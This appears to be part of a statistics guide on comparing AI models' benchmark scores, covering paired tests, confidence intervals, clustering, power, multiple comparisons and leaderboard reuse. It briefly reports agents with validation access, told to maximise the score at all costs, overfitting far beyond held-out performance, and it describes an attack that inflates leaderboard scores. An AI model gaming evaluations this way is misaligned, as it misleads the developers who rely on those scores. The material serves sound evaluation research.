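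If a developer tests the incumbent and the candidate with the same prompts, temperature, judge, hardware and resource limits, a change in the harness won't look like a change in the model. Identical settings can still favor one model, since the candidate may do better only with the chosen prompt format or memory limit. The developer should therefore use the product's own settings where possible. If users phrase their requests in many ways, the suite should include several versions of each prompt.

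Prediction noise remains even in a fixed harness. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, can make a model's run repeatable, but Wang calls this brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. The candidate has different weights, so its answers can diverge from the incumbent's for reasons unrelated to ability. Removing the effect of batch size has the same limitation, so the developer still needs several trials per task to measure how much scores vary.

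Server load and outages are also hard to control, especially for a developer who uses another company's servers. Anthropic suggests running the evaluation at several times and on several days. Alternating between the incumbent and the candidate makes it less likely that a slowdown affects only one of them. The developer can also run the incumbent twice, treating the second run as the candidate, to see how large a difference the whole process produces when the model has not changed.

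If different tasks fail to run for the two versions, the developer should rerun them or compare only the tasks that both versions attempted. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing tasks make up 4.6% of the benchmark, more than the gap in the invented example.

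## When is a difference between two models more than chance, and how many tasks does it take to tell?

In the invented example, the incumbent passed 410 of 500 tasks and the candidate passed 395. The developer compares this gap of 3 percentage points with its standard error to find out whether chance could produce it.

### Standard errors with and without pairing

Let $s$ be a model's score on one task, and suppose the $n$ tasks are unrelated. Variances of unrelated quantities add, so the sum of the $n$ scores has variance $n\,\text{Var}(s)$. The mean is that sum divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$:

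$$\text{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{n\,\text{Var}(s)}{n^2}=\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}\qquad\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}}$$

A pass/fail score is 0 or 1, so $s^2=s$ and $\text{Var}(s)=p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The incumbent's standard error of 1.7 points is calculated from this variance. The general variance formula also works for partial credit.

For two models $A$ and $B$, the difference between their scores on a task has the variance

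$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(A,B)$, is positive if the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the developer had tested them on separate sets of tasks, it would be zero, and the standard error of the gap would be

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}=\sqrt{1.72^2+1.82^2}\approx 2.5\text{ points}$$

But both models attempted the same 500 tasks. With pass/fail scores, the covariance is the share of tasks that both models passed minus the product of their pass rates, or $0.74-0.82\times0.79=0.0922$. (Two models with these pass rates and unrelated results would both pass about 65% of the tasks. These two both passed 74%.) The variance is therefore

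$$0.1476+0.1659-2\times0.0922=0.1291$$

and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1291/500}$, or about 1.6 points.

The paired 95% interval for the candidate's change in score is −6.1 to +0.1 points. Without pairing, it would be −7.9 to +1.9. Both intervals include zero, though the paired one barely does.

Pairing requires no extra trials, only a record of each model's result on each task. A reader with only the two published averages must use the wider interval, unless the publisher also gives the correlation between the models' scores (0.59 here), as Miller recommends.

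Pairing results by task helps more when the two models are closely related. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) studies models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits. A compressed model's result typically differs from the original's on about 10% of tasks. At an accuracy near 50%, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error of the gap about 2.2 times too large, compared with 1.6 times in the invented example.

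Error bars can make the difference between two models look more or less certain than it is. In the post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo points out that AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error on each side, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time. Readers who see a space between two such bars tend to treat the difference as certain. With 95% intervals, readers can easily dismiss a significant difference because the intervals overlap slightly. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Separate bars also omit the covariance between the two scores, so a chart of the scores can't replace an interval for the difference.

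### A test that uses only the discordant tasks

For pass/fail scores, the developer can test the gap without a standard error. In 1947 the statistician McNemar noted that only the cases on which two sets of results disagree matter when deciding whether two proportions differ. In the example, these are the 65 discordant tasks. If the two models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 65 tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25:

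$$p=2\sum_{k=40}^{65}\binom{65}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{65}\approx 0.08$$

The sum is the probability of 40 or more heads, about 4%, and the factor of 2 adds equally uneven splits in the other direction. This is the exact McNemar test, also known as the sign test.

By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the developer can't rule out chance. But if the incumbent had won one of the candidate's 25 tasks, the split would have been 41 to 24 and the p-value about 0.047. It would be odd to ship the model in one case and reject it in the other.

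Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which counts only splits against the new model, because they want to know whether compression made the model worse. In the example, this halves the p-value to about 0.04, which is below the cutoff. The test is valid if the developer chose it before seeing the results. Choosing the direction after seeing which model is ahead doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%.

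The exact test needs at least six discordant tasks to give a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. If five tasks all go against the candidate, the p-value is $2\times0.5^5$, or 0.063, and if six do, it is 0.031. So if a candidate fails four regression tasks that the incumbent passes, and passes none that the incumbent fails, the result can't be significant. The developer should still investigate the four failures, especially if each task came from a production incident.

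Tasks on which the models agree add nothing to this test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change. Their method cut MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, by almost half while keeping most of the tasks that did change. This makes sense for compression, where a model's near-ties between answers help predict which answers will change. It is riskier after further training, which may make the model fail tasks it had seemed likely to keep passing.

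### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

The sign test ignores how much better one model did on a task. For partial credit or marks out of five, the developer can use a *permutation test*, which starts from the idea that if the models were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter which score belonged to which model:

1. Calculate the gap between the two mean scores.
2. Toss a coin for each task and, if it lands heads, swap the two models' scores on that task.
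3. Calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the original one.

With pass/fail scores, swapping the two models' results changes nothing on tasks where they agree. The procedure therefore amounts to 65 coin tosses, one for each task where they disagree, and gives the same p-value as the sign test, apart from small random error.

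A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for the gap. It treats the 500 tasks as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks:

1. Draw a task at random, note both models' scores on it, and put it back. Do this 500 times, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the gap on this new set.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times and sort the gaps.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

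The developer must keep the two scores on each task paired. If tasks are drawn separately for each model, the covariance between the models' scores disappears and the interval becomes as wide as the unpaired one.

Wang shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the sign test give nearly the same answer on a large suite. The sign test gives a variance of 65 for the number of tasks lost minus the number gained, which equals the number of discordant tasks (those that only one model passes). The bootstrap gives $65-15^2/500$, or 64.55. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. The bootstrap is more useful for scores that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as a median or the F1 score, which combines false positives and misses.

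Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, which describes software for very large evaluations, recommends these tests:

| Type of score | Test |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | McNemar's test |
| Continuous, with differences that follow a bell curve, on more than 30 tasks | Paired t-test |
| Continuous, with differences that do not follow a bell curve | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Marks on an ordered scale | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
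| More complicated scores | Permutation test |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one model. Mitra uses the exact form of McNemar's test only when there are fewer than 10 discordant tasks, but there is little reason to approximate with more, since a computer can run the exact test almost instantly on thousands.

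### Intervals for small suites

The usual 95% confidence interval can be badly wrong on a small suite. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, its score is 95% and the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

To measure how common such failures are, Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. They drew 100 values for it and, for each value, generated 200 sets of results at each suite size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller suites. The bootstrap also performed poorly, because a small sample represents the population poorly.

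They recommend two alternatives for a single pass/fail score. The *Wilson interval* contains every true pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate in question instead of the observed rate. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

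The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which is how likely each pass rate was thought to be before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the pass rate after $S$ passes and $F$ failures has a beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution.

A third method, the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

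| Method | 19 of 20 passes | 410 of 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 85.4% to 104.6% | 78.6% to 85.4% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 78.4% to 85.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 78.4% to 85.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 78.3% to 85.3% |

With 500 tasks and a score of 82%, the choice of formula hardly matters. Wang treats anything above 100 questions as enough for the usual formula, while Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact cutoff because it depends on the data. A score near 0% or 100% needs a larger suite. The formula's accuracy depends on the number of passes or failures, whichever is smaller, so a regression suite of 500 tasks with two failures counts as a small sample.

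The design of the simulations somewhat favours the Bayesian method. In the main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. They also tried other distributions, such as one for models they expected to do very well. The Bayesian intervals were somewhat less accurate in those tests, but generally did no worse than the usual formula.

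For paired comparisons of up to 100 questions, only their Bayesian methods came close to the right coverage. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals on suites this small, but finds that the Bayesian paired method performs worse beyond about 125 questions. A simpler option is the Bonett–Price interval (2012), which adds one imaginary task to each discordant group before applying the paired formula. With these additions, the example has 41 and 26 discordant tasks out of 502, and the interval is −6.2 to +0.2 points, almost the same as before.

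A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that the candidate is worse, which a p-value does not. If all values of the incumbent's true share of discordant tasks were equally likely beforehand, the split of 40 to 25 makes it about 97% likely that this share is above half, meaning the candidate is worse. That sounds like much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.08, although both come from the same 65 tasks. The probability would be lower if the developer had good reason to expect the update to change very little.

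### Tasks that come in groups

So far, each task has counted as separate evidence. But if a reading test has 16 questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong. The 16 results therefore give the developer less information than results from 16 questions about different passages would.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for this:

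$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}}{n}$$

$D_c$ is the sum, over all questions about passage $c$, of each question's score minus the suite's average score. If scores on questions about the same passage are no more alike than any others, scores above and below the average partly cancel within each passage, and the formula gives roughly the usual standard error. If a model does well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, nothing cancels and the standard error grows. If a model always gets all of a passage's questions right or all of them wrong, each passage counts as one observation. To compare two models, the developer replaces the scores in the formula with the difference between the models' scores on each question.

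Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the questions share | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Variance depends on the square of the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages were worth only about 1,000 unrelated questions.

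If all groups have the same size $m$, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose the 500 tasks in the example came from 100 software projects, five from each, and the score differences had a $\rho$ of 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, and the standard error of the gap would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 points.

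In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a model's score varies between random draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

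Whether tasks share a software project matters less than whether they share a template. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks chosen at random gave a typical standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two projects. Qiu estimates that the 40 concentrated tasks were as informative as about 26 random ones.

Clustering corrections need many groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that draws whole groups instead of single tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and 0% with one project, because results from a single project contain no information about how projects differ. Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals based on clustered standard errors missed the true value too often on small suites, where only a Bayesian model of the groups worked well.

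Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from earlier evaluations and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% for average pass rates on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, published results from three earlier systems were almost as useful as those from ten. Since $\rho$ differs between models, the developer should recalculate it once the new results are available.

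Repeated trials of the same task also form a group. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 36 code-editing tasks and 13 repetitions of each, which gave 468 paired results per model. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, the 468 results carried about as much information as 38 independent ones.

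### How many tasks a comparison needs

The developer can work out the size of suite in advance from the smallest loss that it needs to detect, $\delta$. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a gap is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true loss is $\delta$, the observed gaps are spread around $\delta$ in a bell curve. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, $\delta$ must be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre:

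$$\delta=1.96\,SE+0.84\,SE=2.80\,SE$$

Replacing $SE$ with $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the variance of the score differences, gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a loss of 3 points with a variance of 0.129, the developer needs about 1,130 tasks. Miller's example has a variance of 1/9 and needs 969, which is why Miller suggests that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. Halving the loss to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed.

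With 500 tasks, the developer has only 46% power to detect a 3-point loss, so would miss it more often than not. The same formula, solved for $\delta$ instead of $n$, gives the *minimum detectable effect*, which is 4.5 points for this suite at 80% power. Smaller losses can still be statistically significant, and a loss of about 3.2 points has an even chance of being detected.

The developer has to estimate the variance before the evaluation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot and adding a margin, because the pilot's estimate is uncertain. Results from earlier versions can serve as the pilot. If there are none, the developer can use Wang's rule that the variance is roughly $p(1-p)$. For an accuracy of 82%, this gives a variance of 0.148, so the evaluation needs about 1,290 tasks.

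Comparing two models takes fewer tasks when they rarely disagree. If only 5% of tasks were discordant instead of 13%, about 430 tasks would be enough to detect a 3-point loss. In the tests of long-video question answering in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain from one method was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first method changed far fewer answers.

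Many comparisons use far too few tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of reliability in agents, calculated that its own 60-task suites had a 7.9% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement and a 0.9% chance of detecting a 3-point one. Both figures assume the best case, in which the change fixes some tasks and breaks none.

The same problem arises in slices of a suite, since a suite that is large enough overall may have only 30 tasks in each slice. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, runs significance tests only on large pools of paired questions. For single subject areas, with 30 to 40 pairs each, it reports intervals but no test, and it labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample". By its calculations for refusals, a test needs about 30 discordant pairs before it is likely to detect even a 3-to-1 split.

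### Repeating trials instead of writing tasks

Writing another 630 good tasks may be slow or impossible. The developer can instead run each existing task several times with both models, which reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

One trial per task isn't enough to determine how much of the example's variance of 0.129 is prediction noise and how much is data noise. Assume that 0.100 is prediction noise and 0.029 is data noise. This split is invented but not extreme. The standard error from data noise is then a little over half the standard error from prediction noise. Wang usually found a ratio of less than half on MATH500, and about one-sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint.

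Under this assumption, ten trials per task would reduce the variance to $0.029+0.100/10=0.039$ and the standard error from 1.6 to about 0.9 points. If the gap were still 3 points, the interval would be −4.7 to −1.3, and the developer could be fairly confident of a loss. But the gap might shrink, since the original 3 points came partly from chance.

The number of tasks needed for 80% power would change as follows:

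| Loss to detect | Tasks with one trial each | Tasks with ten trials each (assumed split) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 410 | 120 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 340 |
| 2 points | 2,530 | 770 |
| 1 point | 10,130 | 3,060 |

Using fewer tasks can require more computation, because each task needs more trials. Detecting a 3-point loss takes 1,130 trials per model if every trial uses a new task, 2,000 if the existing 500 tasks are run four times each, and 3,400 if 340 tasks are run ten times each. New tasks are therefore the better use of computing time, and repeated trials make sense when good tasks are scarce. More trials can't reduce the standard error on these 500 tasks below the 0.8 points that come from data noise.

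For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller describes a method that takes less compute. The developer scores each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option, which eliminates prediction noise.

When each task has several trials, the developer should average each model's trials on each task and then compare the 500 pairs of averages, using the paired standard error, a permutation test or the bootstrap. Treating the 5,000 trials as separate tasks would repeat the clustering mistake and make the interval too narrow.

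### Significant, important and neither

A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues could confidently detect losses of 0.3% by combining several benchmarks. Whether such a loss matters depends on what the developer gains in return, such as a much cheaper model, and on which tasks the new model fails.

With enough trials, any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, however small. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of being right on each and the other 61%. One trial per question is too few to detect the difference, but thousands would make it clear. Yet if each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%. So the developer needs a separate standard for how large a difference is worth acting on.

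When a small suite detects a loss, the measured loss can be larger than the true one. With 500 tasks and one trial each, a gap must exceed about 3.1 points to be significant. If the true loss is 3 points, every significant result will overstate it.

The more dangerous mistake in a release decision is to read "not significant" as "no change". In the example, the p-value is 0.08 and the interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 0.1, so the data fit a serious regression about as well as they fit no change. A real experiment can be even less conclusive. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback*, a model's result rose by 27.6 points after one change of wording, but the design could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the paper treats the effect as neither shown nor ruled out.

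A developer who ships whenever the test finds no significant loss also has an incentive to run fewer tasks, because that is the easiest way to pass. A candidate that is truly 3 points worse would pass 54% of the time with 500 tasks and about 87% with 100. A non-inferiority test removes this incentive by requiring evidence that any loss is smaller than the tolerance.

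## What changes when many models, suites and checkpoints are compared?

Suppose a developer tests a candidate for losses in 20 slices, each at the 5% level. If the candidate is no worse on any slice and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Comparing every pair among $K$ models takes $K(K-1)/2$ tests, so four models need 6 tests and nine need 36. These tests are not independent, because each model appears in several pairs, and this somewhat lowers the risk of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests gave a false alarm in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests.

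### Corrections for many tests

A family of tests is all the tests behind one claim or decision, and the *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among them. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false alarms among the results a procedure declares significant. A false discovery rate of 5% allows about two false alarms in 40 significant results, while a family-wise error rate of 5% means that 19 families in 20 contain no false alarms.

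The simplest way to control the family-wise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's procedure (1979) gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many real differences. For $m$ tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the ones before it are significant.

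The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate, here at 5%. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of $m$ p-values is at most $0.05k/m$, then declares the results with the $k$ smallest p-values significant. Control of the false discovery rate is guaranteed if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

Suppose a developer tests a candidate for losses in six languages:

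| Slice | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.018 |
| Hindi | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.045 |
| French | 0.027 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.108 |
| Arabic | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.108 |
| Spanish | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.108 |
| Japanese | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.400 |

Without a correction, five languages show a significant loss. Bonferroni leaves only German, and Holm leaves German and Hindi. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four, including French. The p-value for French is above its own limit, but French still counts because the larger p-value for Arabic is below its limit.

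The last column reports Holm's result another way, as adjusted p-values. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes the correction as multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then taking a running maximum and capping it at 1. That is why French, Arabic and Spanish share a value.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the 16 main tests were significant before Holm correction and six after. The correction worked as intended, since the test that dropped out was a negative control, where there should have been nothing to find. In experiments with planted effects, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found that Benjamini–Hochberg detected more of them than Holm did, but also flagged many more false effects. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore suits screening, where someone will investigate each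 flagged slice anyway, while Holm is better for a public claim that one model beats another.

Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real losses harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.11. In the invented example, detecting a 3-point loss would take about 2,380 tasks instead of 1,130. Teams have to consider this when they set a release rule, because a missed loss may do more harm than a false alarm.

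The size of the family matters too. A ranking of nine models contains eight claims about adjacent models, but a developer who looked at all 36 pairs and reported the eight most striking has made 36 comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics* fixes its families before looking at any p-values, which prevents anyone from shrinking a family afterwards to make a result significant.

### Two published rankings, tested again

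*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing evaluations and tests a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions. The models scored between 69.4% and 89.9%. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, and the other two were gaps of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

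An ordinary unpaired test gives each of these three gaps a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03, so each would be significant as a single comparison. After adjustment, all three have a p-value of 0.065 and narrowly miss significance. They share a value for the same reason that three languages do in the table above. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the results by question, and a paired test might well find all three gaps significant. It's also unclear whether all nine scores came from the same harness.

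Mandujano Reyes had question-level results for six open models of roughly 7 billion weights on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions across 14 subjects. Accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

A *mixed model* analyses all six language models together instead of pair by pair. It treats each score as a sum:

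$$\text{score}=\mu+\alpha_{\text{model}}+u_{\text{subject}}+\delta_{\text{question}}+\epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\alpha$ is how far a given language model lies above or below it. These are *fixed effects*, the quantities the developer wants to know. The *random effects* $u$ and $\delta$ are how much easier or harder a subject or a question is than usual, and the analysis treats them as draws from a wider population. The remaining variation, $\epsilon$, is noise.

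With two models and no groups of questions, the same approach gives the same result as the paired t-test. With more than two models, it can test all of them at once for any difference, and this test gave a false alarm in 5.2% of simulations with four equal models. It also handles groups of unequal size and estimates how much of the variation comes from subjects and how much from questions. The developer still has to correct any pairwise comparisons that follow for multiple testing.

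A mixed model's result depends on including the right terms. Mandujano Reyes first left out the question term, which lost the benefit of pairing and gave differences a standard error of 1.57 points. Adding it reduced this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of the paired tests. The full mixed model confirmed two of the three differences that had survived correction. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033, so two reasonable methods reached different conclusions about it.

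This version of the analysis cannot account for one model being unusually strong in a subject such as law, because the subject term cancels out of any difference between two models. Accounting for that would require a further term for each combination of model and subject. The analysis also assumes the same noise for every pair of models, although two checkpoints of one run disagree on fewer questions than two unrelated models do. A separate paired test may be more precise for two such checkpoints.

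### Why the best checkpoint disappoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to overstate its performance, even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all of which truly pass 80% of tasks, and tests each one on the same 500 tasks. By Wang's rule, the difference between two of their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The noise specific to each checkpoint therefore has a standard error of $1.8/\sqrt2$, or about 1.3 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre, so the top checkpoint will score about 82.4% on these tasks but average 80% on new ones.

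| Equally good checkpoints | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint still helps if the checkpoints really differ. If their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer among 20 will appear about 3.0 points better than average but will really be about 1.2 points better. The developer should choose that checkpoint but expect its true pass rate to be lower than its score.

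Retesting the winner on the same tasks removes only the part of the excess in its score that came from prediction noise. Testing it on tasks that played no part in the selection removes all of the excess. This also makes the comparison with the incumbent fair, because the score that made a candidate the best of 20 is likely to be inflated.

The size of this effect in practice depends on the benchmark. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks of image, signal and text classification. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, and chose the best one first by test-set score and then by score on separate data. Choosing by the test set gained nothing in 48.3% of runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, nearly always because both methods led to the same combination. The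 figure was only 12.9% on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs.

The average gain was real but usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way. In a release decision, the models often aren't tuned the same way, because the developer may have tuned the candidate on the suite but not the incumbent.

### Reusing one suite for many decisions

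A developer who keeps using one private suite to decide what to try next has a related problem, because each decision carries a little information about those particular tasks into the next model, even if no one sees the questions. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse because each new model depends on earlier results.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) use an attack on a competition leaderboard to show how far repeated submissions can inflate a score. The attacker submits many lists of random yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each list kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 questions, the final score would be about 61%, although the answers are still random and would score 50% on new questions.

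Their remedy, the *Ladder*, limits what each submission can reveal:

1. Keep the best published score so far.
2. Score the new model privately.
3. If it beats the published score by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

With a step of 1 point and a published best of 80%, a model that scores 80.7% gets "80%" back, and a model that scores 81.4% gets "81%". The developer therefore can't see small chance gains and build on them. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score grows at most as $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, ignoring constants. Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

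A second version automatically sets the step to one paired standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one. In the invented example, the step would be 1.6 points. This is a lenient threshold, equivalent to a one-sided test at about the 15% level.

Ordinary development has shown far less overfitting than the attack suggests is possible. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on the competition website Kaggle and got almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had hardly overfitted. A later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little evidence of severe overfitting. On newly collected test images, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but the order of the models held. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images.

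One explanation is that successful changes are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description, which has little room for quirks of the test data. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, a one-bit form of the Ladder, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

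The safety disappeared when the agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

Suites with many slices are easier to overfit because a model can set a record in more ways. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the Ladder's protection weakens as the number of separately reported criteria grows. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using software that sent each prompt to one of two models. In 95% of trials, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, even though the leaderboard revealed only results that no earlier submission had beaten on every criterion. When the feedback covered only a single overall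 score, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A cautious developer can report slice results freely on a working suite and much more sparingly on the one that decides releases.

### Stopping as soon as the result is significant

A developer might run the 500 tasks in five batches of 100, check the p-value after each batch, and stop once it falls below 0.05. A significant result could arise by chance at any of the five checks, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. If the developer kept adding tasks and checking without limit, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

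*Group-sequential* tests repair this with stricter limits at each look. Pocock (1977) uses the same limit throughout, while O'Brien and Fleming (1979) make it very hard to stop early and keep the final limit close to 0.05:

| Tasks completed | Uncorrected limit | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
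| 400 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

*Alpha-spending* generalises the idea. The developer decides in advance how much of alpha, the permitted 5% false-alarm rate, to use by each point in the evaluation, and calculates the limits from that.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's approach to stored results from a leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. For pairs more than 2 points apart, it usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation work. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, so a developer comparing close versions should expect smaller savings. The paper did not correct for the number of pairs compared.

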